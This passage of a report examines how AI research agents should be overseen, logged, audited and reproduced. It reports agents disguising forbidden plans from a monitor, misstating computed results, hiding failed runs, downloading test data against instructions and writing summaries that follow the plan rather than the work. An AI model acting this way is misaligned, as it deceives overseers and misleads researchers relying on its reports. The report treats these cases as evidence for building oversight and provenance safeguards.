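Some of the errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals came from the same prompt. An agent team that ranks ideas by how well they fit its brief could easily have the same weakness.

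But TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have led to better work. The human figure of 77% also comes from pairs selected for a clear preference; before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that models do not share experts' preferences, but rather weak evidence that the experts' choices are better.

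The main difference between the two kinds of task is feedback. Chen and colleagues' agents learned within the hour whether an idea had worked and could discard it if not. With 150 attempts, they did not need good judgment about any single one. Sherburn's models had to be more selective, but they too saw the outcome of each experiment before they designed the next. In TASTE, no result ever comes back, and the same is true, for months at least, of a real decision about what to study. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

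People also have to build the feedback that guides the agents. In Chen and colleagues' study, people chose the faults, validated the benchmarks, banned shortcuts such as copying a stronger model's answers, and kept one test hidden. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to new tests. Once people have made sure that the score measures what they care about, they can leave the search for a method to agents.

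### When approval is only a signature

A "human in the loop", which many descriptions of agent systems offer as the safeguard, works only if that person has enough time, expertise and information to refuse.

The researchers in TASTE had 90 minutes to rate fifteen proposals, or six minutes each. They agreed 53% of the time, which is the level of agreement to expect when qualified people approve proposals quickly. In 17% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed, one of the two researchers had misread the text. More time would help prevent misreadings, but not the 21% of disagreements that came from different views of what matters. Even six minutes per proposal is too long for a large project, because at that pace one person would need 160 hours to review the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed.

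People need expertise in the subject of each decision they make. A further 9% of the disagreements arose because one researcher did not know the relevant earlier work, and Baig and colleagues recommend keeping raters to their own narrow areas. Sadeghi, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) warn in *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle* that people new to a field may not know which questions to ask about an AI system's output. This applies to a doctoral student approving a plan that uses an unfamiliar method, and also to a senior professor approving one outside their own subject.

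Information is the hardest condition to meet, because the approver usually reads what the agents have written about themselves. In 8 of the 39 cheating cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. One agent planned to build training data that resembled the benchmark for flattery, and reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording. The monitor read the code, and none of the disguised methods came near the top of the rankings. A person who read only the description might well have approved them. The count is a minimum, since it includes only the attempts that a later search found. According to Chen and colleagues, the agents behind those attempts were not trying hard to hide.

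Even a well-informed approver will hesitate to refuse once the money has been spent and the paper is written. This is a reason to put approval points before the expensive steps. Keeping them few allows each to get proper attention. For the most important ones, two people can judge separately and then discuss their judgments. In TASTE, discussion raised agreement from 59% to 68% among judgments that the researchers held with strong confidence. It didn't raise agreement among less confident judgments, so an unsure approver may need more evidence instead of more discussion.

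A team can test its approval points by mixing a few plans with known faults in with the real ones, without telling the approver. If the approver accepts the faulty plans, the approval step provides little oversight.

A study needs more human involvement when a wrong result could do more harm or when the error would be harder to catch. The roles below follow from the evidence so far and are not rules set by any journal or funder.

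| Stakes | Ease of checking | Example | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy: a trusted score and hidden test data | Improving a program on a public benchmark | Approve the question, the score and the budget; at the end, inspect the best method and the number of attempts |
| Low | Hard: only expert opinion | Picking an idea for a small pilot study | Choose the question from the agents' proposals; approve the interpretation |
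| High | Easy: a mechanical check | A machine-checked proof about a security system | Confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim; approve publication |
| High | Hard: needs new data | The tree study, if a city will base its planting on it | Approve all seven decisions, with a specialist for the design and plan; get new data before making strong claims |
| Harm possible during the work | Easy or hard | Trials on patients; work with dangerous materials | Approve every experiment before it starts; set limits that agents cannot change |

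## Recording what the agents did

People who approve a study from the agents' own description can miss what went wrong, and so can later readers of the paper. A record made during the work lets them check that description. It should allow an outsider to see who or what made each decision, trace every reported number to its source, find the runs the team abandoned, and rerun the analysis.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* measured how much such a record helps an AI auditor find faults, such as leaked test data and selective reporting, in the work of two research systems from 2025. When the auditor had only the finished paper, it judged correctly whether a study was faulty 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. A newer auditor would probably do better, but no auditor can find a discarded run in a paper that leaves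 it out.

Suppose a team of agents trains a program to recognise cracked concrete in photographs of bridges. Half of the test photographs show cracks, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The paper's abstract reports 91.3%, compared with 89.0% for the standard method.

### What to record

To check the 91.3%, an outsider would need at least the following.

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Model | The name the team requested, the name the provider reported, the date |
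| Settings | Standing instructions to each agent, sampling settings, random seeds |
| Prompts and messages | Everything each agent received, including messages from other agents |
| Tool calls | Each command with its input, output, time and any error |
| Code and data | The exact version of every file, the software libraries and the hardware |
| Runs | Every run the team launched, including crashed and discarded ones |
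| Evaluator verdicts | What each evaluator judged, its verdict and its own version |
| Human interventions | Who stepped in, what they decided and what changed as a result |

The table needs two names for the model because a provider can change the model behind a name without notice. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a logger that stores both names, along with the complete text sent to the model at each step. In the tree study, that text would show that the analyst never learned about the sixty missing sensors.

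Recording who made a decision is harder, because people and agents often shape it together. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) tag each event as the user's own, suggested by the AI, carried out by the AI, or revised by the user. A suggestion from the AI keeps its tag until the researcher explicitly confirms it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a more basic log of every message between one scientist and the agents and among the agents themselves. A reader can work out who was responsible for what, but only by going through the messages.

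Software libraries are easy to overlook. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks, files that combine code with its results. Only 879 reproduced the original result, and missing or unusable libraries were the most common cause of failure.

Agents don't reliably produce these records on request. Lee and colleagues asked for files such as a dated plan, a training log for each random seed and a list of everything the agent had attempted. The required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. Even GPT-6 Astra, which had by far the fewest integrity failures, had this problem in 9 of its 15 submissions. The software that runs the agents should therefore do the logging.

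### The record behind one number

A provenance record for the accuracy figure in the bridge study might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "91.3% accuracy" in the abstract of draft 4, from the writer agent |
| Evidence | Results file, row "mean test accuracy", value 91.3 |
| Calculation | Average of runs 1, 2, 3 and 5 (90.8, 91.1, 91.5 and 91.8) |
| Inputs | Training code, version 12; 2,000 test photographs, version 2 |
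| Runs launched | Five, identical except for the random seed |
| Run left out | Run 4, accuracy 49.8%; the analyst agent gave the reason "training failed" |
| Check | Number checker, version 2: the claim matches the results file |
| Human decision | The project leader approved draft 4; nothing indicates that the leader saw run 4 |

If the entries about run 4 and the number of launches were missing, the record would still look complete, because the abstract matches the results file, the reported average is calculated correctly and the automatic check passes. But the average of all five runs is (90.8 + 91.1 + 91.5 + 49.8 + 91.8) / 5 = 83.0%, six points below the standard method.

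That average is not a good summary either, since no run scored near 83%. An honest abstract would report that four runs reached about 91% and one did no better than guessing. Five runs are too few to tell how often the method collapses, but an engineer choosing a method for inspecting bridges would want to know that it can collapse.

Whether the team may leave run 4 out depends on why it failed. If a disk fault corrupted the photographs, the run provides little evidence about the method, and a footnote is enough. If the training was unstable, the failure is one of the study's results. The error messages and training curve in the run log should show the cause, so the team has to keep them for failed runs too.

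Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 runs in which agents attempted AI research tasks and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost. They propose a graph of the whole project in which each dead end has its own entry, with the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. *XScientist* (2026) uses a similar graph and includes broken and repaired versions of the code, because someone who sees only the last successful experiment cannot know whether the team quietly dropped a failed baseline. Such a graph can contain only what the system recorded.

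A claim-evidence link would also help readers catch numbers that no run produced. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report in which an agent wrote that trimming a neural network had cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The recorded computation gave 1191.4, the same as for the untrimmed network. The agent had halved the number in the text, assuming that hardware could skip the removed parts. Anyone who followed a link from the 596 would have found no matching result.

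### Why a list of tool calls is not enough

Many agent systems already log their tool calls. In the bridge study, such a log would contain five training runs, one calculation and one edit to the abstract, among hundreds of other entries. All of them would be accurate, but none would show which four runs the 91.3% came from or what happened to the fifth.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) makes the same point about established provenance standards, which document what a system ran but not why a claim is correct. Yin and colleagues distinguish where a sentence came from and what evidence supports it, which are easy to confuse. A sentence can derive from an earlier draft without any support in the data. A tool-call log may be enough to reconstruct the sentence's origin, but a reader deciding whether to believe it needs the link to the evidence. Yin and colleagues also want separate entries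 for who accepted a result and for human instructions that changed the course of the work.

Even capable auditors fail in practice to recover all this from a complete log, though it is possible in principle. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) found this in *DiscoveryAgent* when they compared records from three research systems. Each system had built a program to classify variable stars. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each final report, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. They scored the auditor on F1, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of claims it flagged that had in fact been altered. A perfect score is 1.

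The auditor scored 0.965 with the records from DiscoveryAgent, the team's own system, and 0.268 with the report alone. DiscoveryAgent files each query with its report, code and results. Scores for the two other systems were lower, even though their logs were available. In one case, the report no longer contained a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments in the log, and all three auditors missed it. In another case, the true value was in a second file, which a summary referred to, and only three of six auditors noticed that the report gave 58.7% instead of 44.3%. The team tested its own design on errors it had planted, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other studies. The missed errors are still good evidence that a complete log can be too disorganised to use.

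### Three proposals

Three proposals from 2026 would organise the record differently. All three build on older standards for documenting data and software, extending them to AI.

The proposal from Yin and colleagues, published in August, gives an identifier to every draft, data table, program version and sample that agents produce, and to every scientific claim. A log records each event that turns one of these artefacts into another, each evaluator's verdict and each human instruction. Every final claim must have a link to its evidence, a failed check or an explicit "unsupported" label. In their example, a draft gives a value of 87.4, a checker finds 84.7 in the results of run 7, and the log keeps both values and the version of the checker. A reviewer could ask for a list of all such mismatches without reading the rest of the log.

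In this scheme nobody overwrites an entry. If the bridge team corrects its 91.3% figure, the old claim stays in the log beside the new one. Yin and colleagues regard how much detail to record as the hardest open question, because each field would have to decide which artefacts should have an entry.

*Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, April 2026) proposed treating the use of AI as a "research object", a package of files that documents one part of a study. The proposal was meant to move past the debate over whether AI is an author or a tool. The package contains the prompts, inputs, outputs, logs and a record of how people edited the AI's text. A one-page inspection card at the front lists the model, its settings, its intended use and what people checked. With a card for the bridge study, a reader could quickly see which model the team had used and who had verified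 the results, but could not trace the 91.3% to particular runs.

The demonstration covers a single task, in which a small Llama model drafted a literature review from human-written notes. Binkyte and colleagues argue that the package should also include how a team of agents is organised and what each agent did, but they have not tried this.

Automatic logging is central to the proposal in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, July 2026). Mo argues that records have to make up for agents' lack of accountability, and that research software should write them as the work proceeds because nobody can document 10,000 overnight experiments afterwards.

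Mo's log would also record scientific intent by labelling each action with its phase, such as forming a hypothesis or analysing data, and noting the reason for it. The software would track which results depend on which data, so if someone corrected the bridge photographs, it would flag the 91.3% figure for review. Mo acknowledges that this would cost money and take up storage, could shut out poorly funded groups, and might discourage researchers from exploring unfinished ideas. No major journal required authors to submit such logs when Mo was writing.

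The proposals differ mainly in what they document. Yin and colleagues document claims and other artefacts, Binkyte and colleagues document the use of a model, and Mo documents the whole workflow. A team could combine them by logging automatically, linking its claims to the evidence and putting an inspection card on the front. If it has time for only one, it should probably link the numbers in its abstract and main tables to the evidence, which would expose misplaced numbers like those Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. None of the three papers tests whether its scheme helps reviewers find errors, so the best evidence for any of the schemes is indirect and comes from experiments like Queen and colleagues'.

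### Keeping the record trustworthy

A log that the agents can edit is weak evidence about what they did. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, points out that a tampered log looks exactly like a genuine one unless it has cryptographic protection.

The usual protection against unnoticed changes is a checksum, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. With the common SHA-256 method, changing a single character produces a different code. Programs can also chain log entries together by including the previous entry's checksum in each new one. If someone later deletes the entry for run 4, the checksum stored in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it.

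Brueckner and colleagues' free research assistant, from the company K-Dense, uses checksums and keeps two records. The agent writes its hypotheses and decisions in a notebook, where it can add entries but not erase them. The application monitors the agent's actions and records them in a log, which the agent has no tool for changing. Each link between an action and a file is labeled "observed" if the application detected it directly, "inferred" if another action could have caused the change, and "declared" if the only source is the model's own statement.

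Checksums also show when a claim is out of date. If the bridge team fixes a bug and recalculates its results, the abstract may still contain the old 91.3%. The assistant would mark the notebook's reference to the results file as stale because the file has changed since the agent wrote the entry.

Brueckner and colleagues list gaps in the log. For example, it does not yet capture the software environment, and it skips checksums for files above 512 megabytes, although it marks each omission. The company compared the assistant with two competitors but scored only the finished output, so it did not test the log's value to an outside reader.

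Someone who controls the entire log can defeat a chain of checksums by altering an entry and recalculating the checksums that follow. To guard against this, the team should regularly send the latest checksum, or preferably a copy of the log, to an archive outside its control. A university library or data repository could hold it for as long as the law and the funder require. If the team then deleted run 4 from its log the night before submission, the log would no longer match the archive's copy. Independent storage cannot help if the software never logged the run, so logging has to start before the first experiment.

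### Unreliable reasoning, retired models and varying output

Logs often include the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that this text can be persuasive even when it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises 2025 research in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

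The analyst in the bridge study wrote that it had left out run 4 because "training failed", but it might equally have left the run out because the score was low. Reviewers can check the stated reason against the log. If the log shows that the analyst opened the score before it excluded the run, and the registered plan has no rule for excluding runs, run 4 belongs in the average whatever the motive. Researchers can also test written reasoning by replacing one step with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the model did not depend on that step.

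Mo points out that science has never required a full account of how an idea arose. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said that the structure of benzene had come to him in a dream. Scientists need to know whether the evidence supports the claim, and a good record can establish that without explaining the model's inner workings.

Withdrawn models are a more practical problem. Nearly half of the papers on language technology published since 2023 use a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, according to *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), which examined 74,029 papers. Providers can withdraw these models quickly. The provider withdrew four of the eight model versions studied in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) a month after the measurements. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026)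 points out that recording the precise model name, version and date does not solve this, because nobody can run a withdrawn model.

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* proposes a checklist that includes a plan for what happens after a model is retired. As one option, *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) suggests comparing a closed model's results with those of an open model, which the team can archive along with the data. The team should also save every output of the closed model.

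The effect of retiring a model depends on what the model did. If it only wrote the code for the bridge study, anyone can still run that code on the saved photographs and get 91.3%. If the model itself judged whether each photograph showed a crack, its saved answers are the only evidence left.

Even a model that remains available may answer differently each time. Binkyte and colleagues note that this can happen even with the same settings and a fixed random seed, so they aim only for "approximate" reproducibility, in which a rerun gives functionally similar output. *NovaFabric* goes further and calls running an agent again "a new experiment, not a reproduction". Mo recommends fixing and recording the seeds where possible, repeating the work where it is not, and reporting how much the results vary. The paper should also list what nobody can reproduce. For the bridge study, that list would include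 the agents' conversations but not the final calculation, if the team has kept the code and the photographs.

### Logs that are confidential or too long to read

A full log can contain patient data, unpublished findings or details of a security flaw. Binkyte and colleagues suggest replacing sensitive text with its checksum and giving different readers different levels of access. A reviewer might see the settings and checksums, while a trusted auditor sees a redacted log. If a dispute arises, the team can show an investigator the original text, and the investigator can confirm that it matches the checksum.

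Checksums do not hide short or predictable entries well. If the hidden text is either "cracked" or "sound", anyone can calculate both checksums and see which matches. Adding a long random string to the text before calculating the checksum prevents this, as long as the string stays secret.

Yin and colleagues add a rule that redaction may hide the content of an event but not the fact that it happened. Otherwise a reader cannot tell private evidence from missing evidence. The bridge team could withhold photographs of a guarded site, for example, but it would still have to list run 4.

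The length of the logs is probably the hardest problem. Maier's 936 agents kept a ledger of 1.92 million numbers, and a long project can produce millions of lines of logs and code, so people turn to the agents' summaries instead. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 programming sessions. The summaries mentioned about one in eleven of the 355,942 actions in the logs.

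That figure is not alarming in itself, because any summary leaves things out. But the share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader could not use it to identify problems. The further the agents departed from their plan, the more their summaries tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. These were programming sessions, but research agents write their reports in much the same way.

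A summary is safer if each statement links to the log entries that support it, and if the software, not the agent, supplies the basic counts. A count such as "five runs launched, four reported" would be enough to prompt a reader of the bridge paper to check run 4.

Teams can also save effort by varying how much detail they record. Yin and colleagues suggest simple identifiers and checksums for most artefacts and full evidence links for the most important claims. Binkyte and colleagues would leave exploratory uses of AI out of the record. This is risky for a team of agents, because it would be easy to call a run exploratory after it had failed. It is better to log everything and be selective about what people read. Mo would run automatic checks on the whole log, have people inspect random samples and anything the checks flag, and reserve full review for high-stakes claims.

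People can find far more in a long record if it is well organised and they have help searching it. Queen and colleagues gave eight reviewers an hour to look for planted errors in a paper. Four of them had the paper and its code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the structured record and an AI agent that could search it, and found an average of 3.50 each. The groups were tiny, and the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the record from that of the agent.

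During one review, the AI agent also used this record to find an error that nobody had planted. It traced some of DiscoveryAgent's predictions to test data that the system had downloaded against instructions, and identified the round in which this had happened. Queen and colleagues had a saved state from the end of round 5, so they blocked the download and reran only the later rounds instead of starting the whole project over.

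## Reproducing, replicating and proving the results

A good record lets a reader trace the 91.3% figure in the bridge study to four particular runs, but it cannot show whether the training code has a bug or whether the program would recognise cracks on other bridges. Someone has to repeat part of the work to find that out, and which part depends on the claim.

| Kind of claim | Strongest available check | What a pass leaves open |
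|---|---|---|
| A number computed from data | Someone else writes new code from the paper and runs it on the raw data | Whether the data and method suit the question |
| A general pattern in the world | New data, with the analysis fixed in advance | Whether it holds in other places, and what causes it |
| A theorem | A machine-checked proof whose formal statement people have confirmed | Why the theorem is true and whether it matters in practice |
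| A laboratory finding | A new experiment in another laboratory | Whether the effect carries over to patients or to use outside the laboratory |

### Running the code again

The easiest way to check a computed result is to rerun the same code on the same data, but often the code isn't available. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues randomly sampled 100 papers with experiments from the conference's main track. Their system, AuditOwl, uses an AI agent to look for the code behind each result and compare it with the paper. A second pass tries to refute every finding. Of the papers sampled, 87% had released code, but AuditOwl located the code that produced every result it traced for only 8%.

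AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with code, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most were missing code or mismatches between the paper's description and what the code does, so gaps between text and code are not limited to papers by agents. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged two wrong and another ten trivial. A result with missing code lacks support but may still be correct, so the findings don't mean that hundreds of published results are false.

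Journals that require authors to share data and code do much better on this test, but articles that pass can still contain substantive errors. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, summarises a World Bank team's post from November 2026 about an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science. The auditors could reproduce 85% of the articles, yet 26 of the 110 contained substantive coding errors. Only about 17 articles failed, so at least nine of the 26 with errors must have passed.

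The World Bank team was probably citing other people's work, because its figures match those in Brodeur et al. (2026), a study published in *Nature* in April. Teams of human researchers did the checking in that study.

Rerunning code repeats any error in its instructions. *Can AI do replications?* describes such an error in a study of patents. The code was meant to calculate changes within each city but never sorted the data by city. Suppose city A has 100 inventors one year and 110 the next, and city B has 400 and then 420. If the rows are in order of year (100, 400, 110, 420) and the code subtracts each row from the one below it, it gets 300, −290 and 310. The true changes are 10 and 20. A rerun on any computer would give the same wrong numbers, so the paper would count as reproducible.

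Better checks leave more of the original work behind. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types of reproduction, which would expose different faults in the tree study:

- **Rerunning the original code on the same data** would catch only an invented or miscopied number.
- **Writing new code from the paper alone** would probably give a figure other than 0.6 °C. The draft mentions 400 sensors and does not say that the agents dropped sixty, so a stranger would have to decide what to do about the gaps. A second programmer is also unlikely to repeat a sorting error.
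- **Varying the reasonable choices** would show whether the result depends on one of them, such as the definition of a heat wave. If the effect changed a lot once the sixty sensors were back, the paper would need a different conclusion.

Brodeur et al. reran code and also tested whether results held when they changed the analysis. After these changes, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of the published size. More experienced teams found less robustness, so the 72% depends partly on the teams' experience.

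All three types use the same data, so a result that was a coincidence of one summer in one city could pass all three, and only a replication would test for that.

### When agents do the reproducing

Agents have made it practical to run these checks on whole journals. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied an automated workflow to the code and data behind 4,452 articles in five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. This figure measures something different from the 85% of claims that Brodeur et al. could reproduce, because a discrepancy can be a single mismatched number in an appendix.

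Deciding what a mismatch means is harder than finding one. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how the conference STAI-X 2026 handled this. Before an agent ran anything, authors filled in a checklist for every table and figure, stating which command produces it, how closely a rerun should match, how long the rerun takes, and which parts outsiders could not reproduce. The agent then checked 133 results from 36 papers, and people reviewed each problem it reported before the authors saw it.

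| Outcome of the agent's first check | Results | Authors needed to clarify or repair something |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 48 | 3 |
| Unsuccessful | 85 | 17 |

Most unsuccessful checks therefore gave the authors nothing to fix. Private data or an experiment too long for the conference's budget can stop a check without casting doubt on the result. A check can also succeed and still need action, as a few did, because a script can "reproduce" a table by printing numbers that the authors saved earlier. The human reviewers approved 20 requests on ten papers and closed them all after the authors responded, although some results remained unverified.

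A paper may be right even when an agent runs the whole experiment and gets a different number. In *RECLAIM (2026)*, a test of agents on 100 machine learning papers, 76 runs followed the published method faithfully and still missed the published result by more than the allowed margin. Nobody had reproduced those papers by hand on the same machines, so the cause could be the agent, the hardware, the random seed or the paper. Dong and colleagues also describe a reproduction project at the ICML 2026 conference, where the organisers withdrew a claim that a paper was wrong after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

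Agents can also err in the other direction. In another test that Dong and colleagues summarise, agents with access to the paper sometimes returned its numbers when missing files made reproduction impossible. The obvious remedy is to hide the published result until the agent has finished.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that trains AI agents to replicate published results. The researchers created 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science. In each task, an agent had to recreate one blacked-out figure from the rest of the paper. It had an hour and one-seventh of a high-end graphics processor, so it usually had to design a smaller version of the experiment. Another AI agent then compared the attempt with the hidden figure, inspected the code, and graded the work on resemblance, support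 for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, good use of computing time and honesty.

The agent they trained, Faraday, is a fairly small model that instructs a much larger coding agent. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and on 60% of the tasks from papers on AI for science, a field it had not trained on. It more often built the mechanism a paper described, while other agents sometimes hard-coded the expected output. When the judge favored Faraday's attempts, researchers who ranked attempts by hand also preferred them.

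These results show that training can make agents more careful at this work. They give much less evidence about whether a paper is right when Faraday's figure agrees with it. Two of the judge's five criteria reward agreement with the paper, so an agent that correctly contradicted a false claim could lose marks. An hour on a fraction of a processor is also a weak test of an experiment that originally took weeks. An effect that fails to appear may only need a larger model or more data.

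### The audit of Saez and Zucman

In October 2026 an audit by AI agents led to a public quarrel. The website *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* covers 138 papers, many with other co-authors, by two economists known for their work on inequality and taxing the rich. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separately audited each paper. They recomputed its main numbers from the authors' files, checked original sources where possible and questioned its assumptions. A third agent tried to refute every problem they reported, looked for ones they had missed and graded the problems that remained.

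The site lists 2,035 problems. It classes 147 as serious enough to change a main number, and 69% of the papers have at least one of these. The economist Tyler Cowen drew wide attention to the site on 28 October by quoting these figures in a blog post of the same title (Cowen, 2026).

Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, points out that the site's author is anonymous and shared no code or data, so nobody could check the audit. Zucman called the site, and especially Cowen's promotion of it, a hit job. He said that researchers had scrutinised the work for years in journals and at conferences, and that its code and data were already public. The posts that Kelkar quotes do not address specific findings. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who welcomes cheap checking by agents, argued that replications must themselves be replicable, and that the missing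 materials were reason enough to ignore this one.

That rule is sound for the totals but too strict for some of the individual findings, which a reader can check without the agents' files. To check one of them, a reader can compare a 2026 estimate of what a British wealth tax would raise with the study it cites. According to the site, the estimate assumes that everyone worth more than £100 million already pays 0.2% of their wealth in tax, whereas the study assumes 1.2% for people worth between £100 million and £1 billion. With the higher figure, the tax would raise about £8 billion instead of £10 billion.

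The totals are far less informative, because they depend on what the agents counted as a problem. The list mixes apparent mistakes with disputed choices and limits of the data. One "moderate" problem is that a paper treats shareholders as paying all of the corporate tax, an assumption economists have long argued about. Another is that a paper has data on Swedish holding companies only from 2000.

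Of the 722 major and moderate problems with a clear direction in the site's breakdown, 703 (97%) make the paper's claim look stronger than it should. This could reflect bias in the papers, but the agents graded each problem by how far it undermined the headline claim, which favours this kind of finding. The same audit of economists with other views would help separate the two explanations, but the site offers no such comparison.

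STAI-X handled similar material much better. A person approved each complaint, the authors saw it before publication, and a shared record held the evidence and the replies. An outside auditor of published work can't force the authors to take part, but can still send them the findings first and release the code.

### How many claims to check by hand

Few people will go through 2,035 alleged problems, and an agent team's output can be just as long. A random sample gives a reader some idea of the whole with a fixed amount of work.

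Suppose 5% of the claims in a large project are wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen claims are all correct is then 0.95ⁿ. For 59 claims this is about 0.048, so a reviewer who checks 59 random claims has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If errors are rarer, the number of claims needed for the same chance rises quickly.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
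|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all 59 sampled claims are correct, the reviewer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%. But in a project with 2,000 claims, nearly 100 could still be wrong. If only one is wrong, a sample of 59 has about a 3% chance of including it, even if the whole paper depends on it. So the reviewer should always check the main claims and use sampling for the rest.

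The calculation also assumes that the check catches every error in the sampled claims. If a reviewer notices only half of them, 59 checks give a 78% chance of finding at least one, and the reviewer needs 119 to get back to 95%. Rerunning code is an especially poor check here because it would pass every claim affected by the sorting error, however many the reviewer sampled.

Checking many results also reveals less when their errors could have a common cause. Fifty-nine numbers from the tree study's results table all depend on the same 340 sensors, so checking them is closer to making one check than 59. A reviewer should spread the sample over different experiments and data sets. Someone other than the agents should draw the sample after the team has frozen the paper, since agents that know which claims will be checked could prepare those and neglect the others.

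### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to rely on checking a sample. Lean, the proof checker used for many recent AI results, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules from the definitions, the axioms and results it has already checked. The check is the same whether a professor or an agent wrote the proof, and regardless of how many attempts failed first.

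To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author first defines "even": *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k*. The formal statement is that for all whole numbers *m* and *n*, if both are even, then *m* + *n* is even. The proof is that *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b* for some whole numbers *a* and *b*, so *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*). The kernel checks and confirms each of these steps.

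Now suppose the author leaves out the 2 and defines *n* as even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = *k*. Every whole number meets this definition. The kernel would still accept a proof, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers. Subtler mistakes are also easy to make. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula may change meaning when copied from a paper.

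A person who knows the subject therefore has to compare the definitions, every assumption and the exact conclusion in the formal statement with those of the theorem in the paper. That person should also use Lean to list the axioms the proof relies on, since an author can add an unproved assumption as an axiom. These checks are much less work than reading the proof, which may run to many thousands of lines for a one-page statement.

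The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows why the comparison matters. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with *n* true-or-false variables can be made true. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, there is a fixed number *c* above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, so none can do fundamentally better.

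In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm, found by AI, whose exponent grows roughly like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). The ratio of this exponent to *n* shrinks towards zero, so for any positive *c*, the exponent falls below *cn* once *n* is large enough. The hypothesis is therefore false.

OpenAI also released a Lean proof, but of a slightly weaker bound than the one in the paper, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, compared the formal statement with the intended result and found it correct for this weaker bound. Since any bound of this kind refutes the hypothesis, the Lean proof is enough to establish the refutation, but the paper's sharper bound depends on the written proof.

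People contributed a good deal after the machine check. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, and OpenAI arranged for three leading theorists to verify and study its own proof. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, had introduced the hypothesis in 1999. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported an even simpler refutation. Mathematicians can use a proof they can follow to see why the hypothesis fails and try the idea on other problems.

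The theorem gives no practical speedup. Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the version of the algorithm that achieves the main bound tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that many results that relied on the hypothesis may still be true. They have lost a supporting assumption, but nobody has disproved them.

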